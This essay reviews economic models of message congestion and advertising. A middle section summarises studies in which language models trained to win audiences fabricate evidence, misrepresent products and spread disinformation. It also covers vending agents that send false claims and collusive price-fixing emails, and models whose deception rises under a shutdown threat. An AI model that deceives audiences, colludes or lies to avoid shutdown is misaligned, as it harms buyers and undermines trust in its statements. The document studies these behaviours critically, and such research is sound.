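(φ/n) × profit of the last seller if read = cost of a message

Say a household reads 20 messages a month and 100 sellers could write to it. The best-placed seller earns about $1 if the household reads its message, and each seller after that earns a cent less than the one before. At 20 cents a message, 50 sellers write. The last of them has a 40% chance of earning 50 cents, which on average exactly covers its cost. Together the sellers net about $5.

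If the cost falls to 5 cents, 80 sellers write and together they net about $8, up from $5, so cheaper messages help the sellers in this example. But if only the original 50 had written, they would have saved $7.50 and netted $12.50. Crowding cuts that gain by about $4.50, because weaker offers replace stronger ones among the 20 that the household reads.

The household may lose too. It keeps reading as long as the average message is worth the effort, so it reads less if the newcomers' offers are also less useful to readers and lower that average. Anderson and de Palma therefore find that a small tax on messages raises total welfare when there is congestion, while a small subsidy raises it when messages are so expensive that people would happily read more than they receive. So a fall in the cost of messages can help at first and do harm once it leads to congestion.

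Crowding can also drive out the more valuable messages. Suppose scented candles earn their sellers $5 per message read and are worth $1 to the reader, while smoke alarms earn $4 and are worth $4. Candle sellers keep adding messages until they just break even. At that point a smoke alarm seller would lose money, so only candle messages remain, even though a smoke alarm message creates more total value. If the candles are not worth the effort of opening a message, people stop reading altogether. Anderson and de Palma call this a Gresham's law of junk mail, after the rule that bad money drives out good.

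### Why senders start to shout

A seller who fears being missed can also send the same message again. *Shouting to be heard in advertising* (Anderson and de Palma, 2010) compared this to a cocktail party where everyone raises their voice because everyone else has. If the reader examines any given message with probability p, a seller who sends m of them gets noticed with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. Each extra copy adds less than the one before, because it helps only if the reader missed all the earlier ones.

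Suppose 100 sellers each earn $10 if a reader notices them, and the reader has time for 100 messages, exactly one from each seller. The table shows the result when a message costs $3, then the results at two lower costs if sellers start sending repeat messages.

| Cost of a message | Messages per seller | Chance of being noticed | Each seller nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 1 | 100% | $7.00 |
| $2.00 | 2 | 75% | $3.50 |
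| $0.20 | 18 | 64% | $2.83 |

At $3 a message, sending a second one never pays, because it is worth at most $2.50, when the reader examines half of all messages. At $2, a second message can pay, and if every seller sends two, none gains by going back to one. Raising the cost from $2 to $3 would then double every seller's profit, even if the sellers never got the extra money back. At 20 cents, the sellers send 1,800 messages to a reader who examines 100.

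Whether a message costs $2 or 20 cents, all 100 sellers could send just one each, the reader would see them all, and nobody would need to send a second. But this outcome is less stable when messages are cheaper. Repeating a message pays only once 39 sellers have done it at $2, but once three have at 20 cents. If AI makes messages nearly free, a few impatient or mistaken senders could therefore set off an escalation in repeat messages that would have died out at the old cost.

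Anderson and de Palma prove that when sellers differ in profitability, a higher cost of sending messages can make almost all active sellers better off, if there are few enough of them that a reader can examine one message from each. They assume that people read a fixed number of messages and that repetition has no persuasive effect of its own. If people need to see an offer several times before they act, some repetition is useful and the case for making messages more expensive is weaker.

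### A model with AI in it

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* models the pollution from AI-made content as a penalty of β ln(1 + ηD) on each buyer's benefit, where D is the volume of AI content, β is how much the pollution bothers people, and η sets the scale. In the model, AI content costs 5% as much to produce as human content and reaches at most 65% of its quality.

In the main simulation, AI more than triples total welfare. The average price falls by 72%, and the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14% to 48%. Welfare declines at high volumes of AI content only when β is large enough. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* sets β at 2, a value its list of parameters describes as "calibrated to produce Inverted-U welfare". The decline therefore results from the choice of β, which was not based on data about how much clutter bothers people.

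Because the penalty is logarithmic, each additional item does less harm than the one before, so the optimal tax per item, βη/(1 + ηD), falls as the volume grows. That would be right if people stopped noticing extra clutter in a market already full of it, but wrong if attention had a breaking point, like a road where traffic flows well until it jams. The model includes no estimate of how close any real market is to the point where welfare starts to fall.

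### Platforms that control the number of advertisements

Congestion of this kind arises where anyone can send messages, as with email, telephone calls or letterboxes. A platform that sells access has reason to prevent it. If a reader sees each advertisement with a probability of one half, an advertiser would pay about twice as much to be seen for certain. The platform can halve the number of advertisements, charge twice as much for each and save on delivery. Anderson and de Palma show that a monopoly gatekeeper sets a price high enough to eliminate congestion. Cheap AI-written messages should therefore crowd an inbox more than a feed in which one company sells a limited number of slots.

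A platform's control over advertising does not protect users who misread the advertisements. *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare* (Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers entertainment and can charge a subscription, show advertisements, or both. Sophisticated users know how often a targeted advertisement makes a product look right for someone it doesn't suit, while naive users underestimate this.

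Suppose a product suits half of all users, and its advertisement looks encouraging to 70% of the people it suits and 30% of those it doesn't. Sophisticated users raise their estimate of the chance that the product suits them from 50% to 70% after an encouraging advertisement and lower it to 30% after a discouraging one. Their estimates still average 50%, so advertising doesn't change how much they buy in total. Fully naive users think an encouraging advertisement proves that the product suits them, so their estimate rises to 100% after seeing one. It falls to 23% after a discouraging advertisement, which makes the average about 62%. Naive users therefore buy too much, even if the advertiser doesn't lie.

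The seller earns more from naive users and passes the gain to the platform in advertising fees. If misleading impressions are common enough, the platform offers a free plan with heavy advertising, which attracts naive users, and a subscription for sophisticated ones. It adds advertisements to the free plan until naive users are barely willing to stay. Naive users' inflated demand also leads the seller to raise its price for everyone. Both groups are worse off than if the platform didn't exist.

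Competition between sellers doesn't remove the harm. Two firms with identical products would normally undercut each other until price equalled cost. But once users have seen different advertisements, some believe the first product suits them better and others prefer the second, so each firm can charge more. If naive users respond strongly enough, the price can exceed what a single firm would have charged without advertising.

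The second reason concerns platforms. Competition between them drives subscription fees to zero and reduces advertising somewhat. But naive users think the advertisements are useful, so a rival can't easily win them over by showing fewer. And each platform still gains by making every advertisement as persuasive to these users as it can.

Acemoglu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the weak-response case in Chen and colleagues, where advertising made brands seem more alike and lowered prices. Which conclusion applies depends on whether advertising makes rival products seem more alike or more different. Personalised AI advertising seems more likely to make them seem different, since each person sees a different case for a different product, but neither model establishes this.

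The platform model also depends on users staying naive. In one extension, people become sophisticated after an encouraging advertisement leads to a disappointing purchase. Heavy advertising then reduces the number of naive users, and subscriptions become more likely. The main results still hold if new users arrive quickly enough. The researchers describe their policy analysis as qualitative, so the size of the harm remains unknown.

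### Charges, bonds, opt-outs and taxes

The simplest remedy for crowding is a charge on each message. Loder, van Alstyne and Wash (2006) object in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communications* that a charge can block valuable messages and let harmful ones through. Suppose every email costs 50 cents. A local choir that gains 30 cents from telling someone about a concert won't write, even if the concert is worth $5 to that person, but a fraudster who expects to make $3 from each email will still send them.

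*Costly Advertising and Information Congestion* (Jinushi, 2023) shows that a charge may also drive out small senders while large ones keep sending repeat messages. Suppose a reader has time for 100 messages, 50 large sellers earn $20 each if noticed, and 50 small ones earn $4. At $2 a message, the large sellers may each send two and the small ones one. If a charge raises the cost to $3, about 17 of the small sellers stop sending, but the large ones still send two each. Unread messages fall from 50 to 33, but the reader now hears from 72 different sellers instead of 78 and spends more time on repeats.

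Jinushi finds that in some cases no fixed charge leads to an efficient result once the race has begun. One alternative is to raise the charge until everyone stops, then lower it gradually until congestion is about to return. Another is to pay for every sender's first message. If enough senders use the offer, a second message is no longer worth sending, but somebody has to fund the first ones and many may go unread. A limit of one message per sender would also work in the example above if senders couldn't pose as several people, which is harder to prevent when software can create and run many accounts.

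Loder and colleagues propose an attention bond, in which a stranger who wants to reach someone must put at risk a sum that the recipient has chosen. The recipient can keep the money if the message was a waste of time. Senders of welcome messages would usually get their bonds back and fraudsters usually wouldn't, so the cost of sending a message depends on what it is worth to the recipient. The scheme relies on recipients returning bonds for messages they liked. A recipient who keeps every bond is charging a price for contact, and Anderson and de Palma argue that people would set such prices too high, as a monopolist does.

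Opt-out lists such as the US Do Not Call Registry let people refuse sales calls. Anderson and de Palma find that such a list is better than a ban because people who want the calls can still receive them. They also conclude that too many people opt out, because people don't consider the profit that sellers lose as a result. This second conclusion depends on their assumption that there is no business stealing. If calls mostly move sales between firms, opting out does society much less harm.

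Taxes on digital advertising address a different problem, the overuse of advertisements that some people misread. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a government that can't tell naive users from sophisticated ones does best by taxing only advertising above a moderate level. It also subsidises the product and free access to the platform, to offset the market power of the seller and the platform.

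A flat tax on advertising revenue is simpler, and a high enough rate improves welfare by pushing the platform towards subscriptions. A low rate may raise money without changing the platform's business model. The flat tax has the same drawback as the flat charge on messages. In this model, a moderate amount of advertising helps people find products that suit them, and a tax high enough to end harmful advertising can end the useful kind too.

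## Simulations of language models rewarded for winning audiences

Besides causing waste and crowding, competition may make AI tools less honest. A company can retrain a language model on whatever its customers respond to, and customers may respond to a false claim as readily as to a true one. Researchers have studied this mainly with simulated audiences, where other language models play the customers, voters or readers.

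### Training on what an audience prefers

El and Zou retrained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to make each text appealing and faithful to its source.

For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Twenty simulated customers, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, read both, commented on them and chose one product to buy. Each customer had a short biography, and one was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

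El and Zou then used the customers' choices to train the model in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to imitate the more popular pitch and discarded the other. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They did the same with simulated voters and readers, using 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing.

Each retrained model competed against its original version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. Llama's sales pitches won about 56% of the time after either kind of training, while Qwen's stayed within one percentage point of 50%. In the other two tasks, the gains ranged from 2.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

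A larger model, GPT-4o, checked each message for harm by answering a set question about it. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
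| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in campaign statements | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

"Disinformation" here means only that GPT-4o found a figure in a message that was missing from the source. For example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the retrained model's post gave 80. This test would also flag a true figure from the model's earlier training, and it would miss a false claim with no number in it. The populism question was about phrases such as "take back", which may be unwelcome in a campaign but aren't false.

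### How large the changes were

The flagged share rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Both exceptions were in Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell. Qwen's posts had the largest relative increase, 189% with text feedback, or about 49 flagged posts out of 1,024 instead of 17.

Some of the other increases are too small to count as evidence. The abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and the percentages convert to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches for the original model and 28, 26 and 26 for the retrained model. Nearly all of the 14% comes from the low count of 18 in the first check.

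El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and type of area. Success rose by similar or larger amounts. Populist language again increased for both models under both methods, and misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 18% on average. For Llama with text feedback, misrepresentation rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, a clearer increase than before. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

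The second set of experiments also shows roughly how noisy the measurements are. An untrained model's writing shouldn't depend on who will later read it, yet untrained Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second. For Llama it was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement in the table is therefore not much larger than the difference between two measurements of the same untrained model. Qwen's rise with text feedback is more convincing, since the rate reached 4.79% with both audiences.

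The abstract also pairs gains and harms that belong to different models or methods:

- **Sales:** The 6.3% gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from Llama after text feedback, which gained 5.9%.
- **Elections:** The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama after text feedback. The increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4%.
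- **Social media:** All three figures come from Qwen after text feedback.

This mixing doesn't always make the trade-off look worse, because Llama's own increase in election disinformation was 26.2%, more than the figure quoted. Setting 7.5% beside 188.6% exaggerates the contrast, because the gains are percentage points above an even match, while the harms are relative changes from a low starting rate. El and Zou presented the work at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning with the same figures in the abstract, and the main results did not change in the later version of the paper.

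### Whether rivalry was the cause

El and Zou attribute the harm to market competition, but their training involved very little of it. The same model wrote both pitches for a product, and no second seller adjusted to the first. The model learned to write whichever version the audience liked better, and a monopolist who wanted more sales could train a model the same way.

Two further experiments would help find the cause of the rise in misrepresentation. In one, customers would rate each pitch alone, and the model would learn from the highly rated ones. If misrepresentation rose just as much, the rise would not depend on head-to-head comparison. In the other, the model would learn from pitches picked at random, to check whether retraining on its own writing changes its honesty regardless of what audiences like. Each of El and Zou's training runs took one to two hours on a single processor,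 so neither control would take long to run.

The results illustrate how rivals' gains can largely cancel out. Every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so the market could not expand and one seller could gain sales only if the other lost them. Retrained models gained an average of 3.2 points in sales against an opponent that had not been retrained. When the two retrained versions of a model competed with each other, the one trained with text feedback led by only 0.2 points. If both sellers retrained their models, they would therefore be roughly back where they started, but any extra misrepresentation would remain.

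### A persuader with no rival

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained a language model to persuade without a competitor. It played the prosecutor in criminal cases tried at London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913. It received a list of the evidence and had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another model, that the defendant was guilty. The instructions included the sentence "Be honest about what you present."

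After each turn, the juror stated a probability of conviction. Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. The score was

reward = final probability − starting probability + 0.1 × format score

The last term is only a bonus for formatting the answer correctly. A prosecutor that moves the juror from 10% to 90% earns 0.8 plus this bonus, whether its claims are true or invented.

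With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 0.37 to 0.86 for one with 8 billion. After training, the juror ended up about 96% sure of guilt on average. An average that high means that fewer than one trial in ten ended below 50%. The juror's final belief was therefore nearly useless for telling strong cases from weak ones. Qiu and colleagues predict a similar loss of information in exam and competition scores when AI is strong.

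The prosecutor also invented more evidence, going from about one fabricated claim per trial before training to more than six after 100 training steps with the stubborn juror. With a neutral juror who started at 50%, 73% of trials contained false information, compared with nearly all trials with the stubborn one. The models also invented more than before in tasks outside the training, where they played a house seller or a nutritionist, and the larger model's count more than doubled.

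Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 trials, adjusting for the strength of each case and the instructions the prosecutor had received. The tactics most closely associated with a large shift included misrepresentation, false information and telling the juror outright what to believe, as well as some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument. The reward favoured any tactic that worked, and inventing evidence was apparently easy to learn.

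Fabrication was easy partly because the juror could not see the evidence list and there was no defence lawyer to expose false claims. The same Qwen model served as the juror and as the auditor who counted fabrications. When given the evidence list, it could identify the kind of false claims that had persuaded it as a juror. A rival with access to the evidence might have reduced the fabrication, and in some economic models competition between persuaders does reveal more of the truth.

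### Deception and hallucination

A false claim is deception if the model can tell that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if it can't. To separate the two, Wei and colleagues collected fabricated claims from before, during and after training. They then asked each version of the model whether the claims were true, both outside the trial and during it, while the model was still acting as prosecutor.

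Both kinds of falsehood occurred. Each version of the model more easily recognised claims from late in training as false, so the inventions had become more blatant. But training also made the model worse at recognising the same false claims, and it made more mistakes while still in the prosecutor's role. Persuasion training seems to have made the model both less honest and worse at understanding the evidence. The test is limited because a model that can identify a claim as false when asked may not have recognised it as false while writing it.

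The distinction matters for a company that wants an individually aligned tool. If all the falsehoods were hallucinations, making the model better at checking facts should remove them. Wei and colleagues tried this by training the model to detect fabrications while it learned to persuade. It became almost perfect at detecting them, yet it used about as many illegitimate tactics as before.

### What safeguards cost

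Giving the prosecutor a full list of allowed and forbidden tactics reduced its use of forbidden ones by 6% for the smaller model and 14% for the larger. Training the models first on examples of honest persuasion reduced it by 16% to 45%. Both effects faded once the models began learning from the juror's beliefs. In some trials, the model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

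Wei and colleagues got a longer-lasting effect by changing the reward, deducting 0.3 for each type of forbidden tactic that appeared in a trial. A tactic then increases the reward only if it raises the juror's probability by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, forbidden tactics were down by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger. When training started from honest examples written by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72% and 60%.

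Pressure on the juror fell more than distortion of the facts did. One reason may be that the penalty applies once per type of tactic, so a prosecutor that has already invented one piece of evidence incurs no further penalty for inventing five more.

The penalty also limited how persuasive the models became. The shift in the juror's belief grew by 27% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger, or by 31% and 48% when they started from the honest examples, compared with roughly 76% and 132% under the original reward. The best combination still gave these small models a balance of persuasiveness and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

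Competition between sellers could matter here, even though the experiment did not include it. A seller that keeps the penalty gives up some persuasive power and may lose customers to a competitor that drops it. When sellers compete for a fixed number of customers, each therefore has a reason to drop the penalty. A monopolist is under less pressure because its customers cannot switch to another seller. This remains a prediction, since none of these experiments let companies choose their own safeguards.

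The safeguard also requires someone to know the truth. In the Old Bailey games, the auditor had a complete list of the evidence. A shop has a similar list of facts about a phone case, such as its material and size, but a campaign has no such list for most claims about what an opponent would do in office.

### Rival businesses run by models that nobody retrained

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse case, in which agents face real rivals but are not retrained. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation run by Andon Labs, several AI agents each manage a vending machine business at the same location for a simulated year. They start with $500, set prices, order stock and compete for the same customers, and they can email one another. They are told to run the business profitably, and their instructions neither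 encourage nor discourage deception.

The researchers examined 2,583 emails written by 13 models, from 20 simulated years. A language model classified each email, and a program compared factual claims with the simulation's records. They labelled 12.6% of the emails misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Every simulated year included some misaligned emails.

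These emails went to other vending agents, not to consumers, so we can infer little about advertising from the rate. About 21% of the misaligned emails were collusive, which could indirectly harm customers. In one, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed that the businesses all charge $2.50 for standard snacks and $3 for water. This is the opposite of excessive competition, since sellers who agree to compete less can keep more of their savings at buyers' expense.

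About 65% of the misaligned emails contained false factual claims, mostly about past payments or deliveries. Much of this looks more like carelessness than strategy. The agents could have checked all 137 false payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of those cases they had read the records within the past simulated day. The main classifier checked 131 emails with false claims and available reasoning, and found none whose reasoning confirmed an intention to mislead. However, it had only summaries of the reasoning, and it also found 69 other emails that seemed innocent but whose reasoning showed knowing misrepresentation.

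The overall rate depends heavily on whether carelessness counts as misalignment. It falls to 4.4% if all the false-claim emails are excluded. Two other classifiers gave similar overall rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. But when one of the researchers labelled 50 emails, all three classifiers caught only 57% of those the researcher considered misaligned, so the true rate could be higher.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email when they were low on stock (1.58 times the odds) or had recently received one from the same business (1.65 times the odds). If an email would otherwise have a 10% chance of being misaligned, the chance is about 15% under either condition. The link with receiving such emails also held when the researchers compared each agent with itself at other times. The link with low stock was weaker under the other two classifiers, where it could be due to chance.

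Capability, measured by a model's rank when running a business alone, had almost no correlation with its rate of misaligned emails (−0.07 across 12 models). Stronger models also did not single out weaker ones. Rates for individual models ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, but some models sent only a few dozen emails or fewer, so their exact order is unreliable.

Rivalry reduced the same 12 models' average profit from $3,076 when they ran a business alone to $1,447 in the shared market. Some of that difference may have reached customers as lower prices, and Li and colleagues don't attribute it to the emails. They also had no emails from a non-competitive version for comparison, because an agent running a business alone has no other agent to write to. The 12.6% is therefore the rate of misalignment under rivalry, and it is unknown how much of it rivalry caused.

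### Separating reward from rivalry

When a company deploys an AI tool in a competitive market, telling the tool to win seems to have much less effect than training it on its wins. *Lying to Win* (2026) tested three models in a game without further training and varied only the stakes described in the instructions. No model deceived when nothing was at stake. When the instructions defined winning and losing, the deception rate was 1.28% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.32% for Qwen-3-235B and zero for GPT-4o. A threat to shut the model down raised the rate to 27% for Gemini and 42% for Qwen, while GPT-4o stayed at zero.

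In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents optimised only to win competitive tasks drifted towards highly deceptive strategies. Agents steered towards honesty could also win, but they needed more forceful rhetoric to do so.

Wei and colleagues give the clearest evidence of what causes the dishonesty, because their prosecutor model had no rival and still fabricated more as training went on. A reward for changing beliefs is therefore enough to make a small model less honest, at least when the audience can't check its claims. None of these experiments trained the same model on the same reward both with and without a rival, so the separate effect of rivalry is unknown. Its most plausible role is to give companies a reason to train on audience reactions and to remove safeguards that reduce their sales.

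### Simulated audiences and real people

Simulated audiences let researchers run thousands of contests without exposing anyone to lies. El and Zou also found that one of their simulated gains carried over to people. They showed 49 pairs of product descriptions to 38 paid participants and asked which description in each pair would make them more likely to buy. The participants preferred the retrained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although each person and each pair contributed many of them.

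This study covered only one model, one training method and the sales task. It confirmed that the training made descriptions more appealing, but it didn't test whether anyone believed a false claim or whether the false claims made the descriptions more appealing. The participants bought nothing. Trials with real customers can measure purchases, but to measure deception they would also have to record what buyers believed and whether they were disappointed.

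A simulated audience may also have weaknesses that people don't share. Wei and colleagues' trained prosecutor learned to write lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". That may work on a language model prompted to report a probability, but a human juror might find it odd. El and Zou warn that GPT-4o mini may be biased toward writing that matches its own style. Training against such an audience can produce tactics, honest or not, that exploit these quirks and might fail with people.

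Real audiences can also punish lies later. A customer who receives a phone case made of the wrong material can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator. The simulated contests ended before any product would have arrived. El and Zou suggest training on real human feedback to find out whether people's outside knowledge reduces the harm. Feedback from a first click would probably not help much, because buyers discover most false claims only afterwards. Returns and complaints would provide more information about those claims.

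If people send AI agents to shop for them, the simulated customers in El and Zou's experiments may be realistic enough for some markets, because real sellers will also be writing for language models. Tactics that exploit a model's quirks would then work on actual buyers, unless the buyers' agents check the sellers' claims before paying.

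## Can audiences protect themselves by comparing rivals or using AI agents?

The prosecutor model that learned to invent evidence faced no defence lawyer, but most sellers have rivals who can profit by pointing out what a seller got wrong or left out. Competition that is zero-sum for sellers can therefore still inform buyers. Suppose one shop's kettle boils faster and another's lasts longer. Each shop advertises only its own kettle's strength, but a buyer who reads both advertisements learns both facts. If the buyer is certain to choose one of the two kettles, any fact that would change the choice helps one of the shops, which then has a reason to publish it.

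### Facts that sellers disclose and facts they leave out

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined this idea for information that the buyer can verify, so sellers can stay silent but can't lie. They found that a sophisticated, well-informed buyer may not need competition. Suppose kettles last two, five or ten years. A buyer who knows this treats silence about lifespan as a bad sign, so the seller of a ten-year kettle discloses it. Silence now suggests two or five years, so the seller of a five-year kettle discloses it too. Only the seller of a two-year kettle stays silent, and the buyer can infer the lifespan from that silence.

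This reasoning fails if the buyer doesn't know that lifespans differ or doesn't wonder why an advertisement leaves them out. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to protect such buyers either, although it can help if the sellers' interests are sufficiently opposed. The kettle shops' interests are opposed on speed and lifespan, but both shops have reason to hide a fault that their kettles share, because a buyer who hears about it may keep using a saucepan.

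*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) models rivals who choose what evidence to produce. In its courtroom example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor acting alone would choose an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows how the investigation works, so the judge considers each flagged defendant exactly 50% likely to be guilty and convicts all 60. A defence lawyer acting alone would produce no evidence, and the judge would acquit everyone.

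If the prosecutor and the defence lawyer can both investigate, the only equilibrium is full disclosure, because the defence lawyer gains by producing evidence that clears the 30 innocent defendants. In this model, anyone can add information that rivals can't remove, so an outcome lasts only if no rival would gain by revealing more.

Suppose the same model has two sellers. Both products are bad, both are good, or only the second seller's is good, and the customer may buy from either seller or neither. In equilibrium, the customer always learns whether only the second product is good, because on that question one seller's gain is the other's loss. But the customer may not learn whether both products are good or both are bad, because both sellers want to seem good.

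Full disclosure is still possible in that case, because when both sellers reveal everything, neither can change the outcome by keeping quiet alone. But both would prefer to reveal less, and Gentzkow and Kamenica find the less informative equilibrium more appealing as a prediction.

### What rivals must be able to do

Gentzkow and Kamenica's model assumes that evidence is free and that the buyer reads all of it and interprets it correctly. They state that no sender in the model can drown out the others with useless messages. This excludes information congestion, the harm that cheap AI-written messages are most likely to cause. Their result therefore applies best to buyers who have time to read what every rival sends.

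Each rival must also be able to reveal as much alone as all of them could together. In slides for a talk with the same title, Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example where this fails. Two drug companies can each test only their own drug, and each drug has a one in five chance of suiting any patient. Half of the patients always take whichever drug seems more likely to suit them. The other half take a drug only if it is more likely than not to suit them. The table shows the share of all patients that one company wins.

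| | The other company stays silent | The other company reveals its results |
|---|---|---|
| This company stays silent | 25% | 40% |
| This company reveals its results | 20% | 34% |

Each company does better by staying silent, whatever the other does, so patients learn nothing. Yet both companies would win more patients if both revealed their results. A merged company would reveal them, so in this case competition reduces information. If each company could commission trials that compare both drugs, a merger could not leave patients better informed, whatever the pattern of demand. The freedom to test and criticise a rival's product therefore matters a good deal. An AI writing tool makes a comparison easier to write but doesn't supply the test results.

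Competition can still help when sellers describe only their own offers. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) found that each of several similar sellers discloses more as their number grows, although disclosure becomes complete only in the limit of infinitely many sellers. In a laboratory study, *Competition in Persuasion An Experiment* (2021), two senders revealed more than one did and receivers earned more, but the senders did not disclose everything, as the theory had predicted they would.

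### Biased assistants whose biases cancel

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, apply this reasoning to AI assistants that each serve their provider's interests. Their main condition is that some weighted average of the assistants' goals comes close to the user's own goal. Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the value that assistant i places on the same outcome. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

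|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages a convex hull. The number ε measures how far the user's goal lies from it, ignoring the constant.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults assistants sponsored by drug companies. Suppose there are two drugs, and each one's maker sponsors an assistant. Each assistant's goal is to maximize the patient's benefit, measured in points, plus 20 points if the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug. The average of the two goals is the patient's benefit plus 10 points, whichever drug the doctor chooses. The constant c removes the 10 points, so ε is 0 even though both assistants are biased.

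In one version of the model, each provider commits in advance to how its assistant will behave. The doctor then evaluates all the assistants and uses only the best one. Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium the doctor does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant.

The proof is short when ε is 0. Suppose that in some equilibrium the doctor did worse than with a perfectly aligned assistant. Any provider could then win the doctor over by offering that assistant, and the patient's benefit would rise. The average of the providers' goals equals the patient's benefit plus a constant, so it would rise too, and at least one provider would gain by switching. No provider can gain by switching in an equilibrium, so this equilibrium can't exist.

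Now suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing, which earns neither assistant a bonus. Competition removes the bias towards one drug but not the bias towards prescribing something, because the average goal still favours both drugs over no drug by 10 points. The best choice of c halves this gap, so ε is 5 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 10 points.

More competitors may reduce the remaining bias, but their number matters less than whether they disagree about the choice at hand. With ten drugs and ten sponsored assistants, the average bias falls to 2 points, because each assistant gets its bonus for only one drug in ten. If every assistant instead got 20 points whenever the doctor prescribed any drug at all, the average bias would stay at 20 points however many assistants there were.

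### What the user has to do

The doctor in this model knows how each assistant behaves, can work out how well patients would do with each, and draws the right conclusions from what the chosen assistant reports. A hospital that tracks thousands of patients might come close to this, but someone who chooses a mortgage once every ten years can't, because the results arrive too late to help with the choice.

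Collina and colleagues also study users who consult every assistant instead of choosing one. Their simplest result for this case requires that a perfectly aligned assistant could teach the user exactly which action is best. Another result relaxes that requirement for a user who honestly reports their beliefs and usually picks the better option, but it assumes that the user's knowledge and the assistants' knowledge largely overlap.

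This user's guarantee is weak for conversations of ordinary length. With two possible actions, the paper's formulas require about 120 trillion rounds to ensure, with 95% probability, that the user's estimate of each action's value is within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a worst case, and real conversations might reach agreement much sooner, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

Biases could also cancel if every provider tried to serve the user but made independent random errors. With ten actions and ten possible sets of facts, the paper's formula shows that 415 such assistants are enough to keep ε at or below 0.1 with 95% probability. Far fewer companies build leading models. Models trained on similar data also probably make similar mistakes, which averaging can't remove.

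To test whether a weighted average of AI assistants could closely match a target set of scores, Collina and colleagues created 100 assistants by rewording one prompt and had each score 1,000 moral scenarios. The target scores came from the same language model with the original prompt. The best weighted average had 52% lower squared error than the best single assistant, which means its typical error was about 31% lower. For film ratings, where the target was the average rating by real people, squared error was 71% lower and typical error about 46% lower. Averages of nine language models' opinions also matched individual people's survey answers better than the best single model did.

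These tests support the idea that a mixture can fit a person better than any one model. They don't show that the theorem's condition holds, because they measure average error, while the theorem requires a small error for every action and every set of facts. Most of the assistants were also variations on a prompt rather than commercial products. In simulated games with up to six providers and a handful of actions, the user never did worse than the theorem allows, and adding a second provider usually helped considerably. The researchers specified the providers' goals in those games, so the results can't show how commercial providers' goals differ.

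### A price that no seller wants to mention

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson showed in 2006 that sellers can all keep quiet about a price even when they compete fiercely. Suppose a printer costs $100 to make. Half the buyers ignore the price of ink and later overpay for it by $60. The other half buy their ink elsewhere, which takes effort they value at $10. Sellers expect to make an average of $30 per buyer on ink, so competition pushes the printer's price down to $70. Leaving aside the normal cost of ink, inattentive buyers pay $130 in total, while attentive buyers pay $70 and spend $10 worth of effort.

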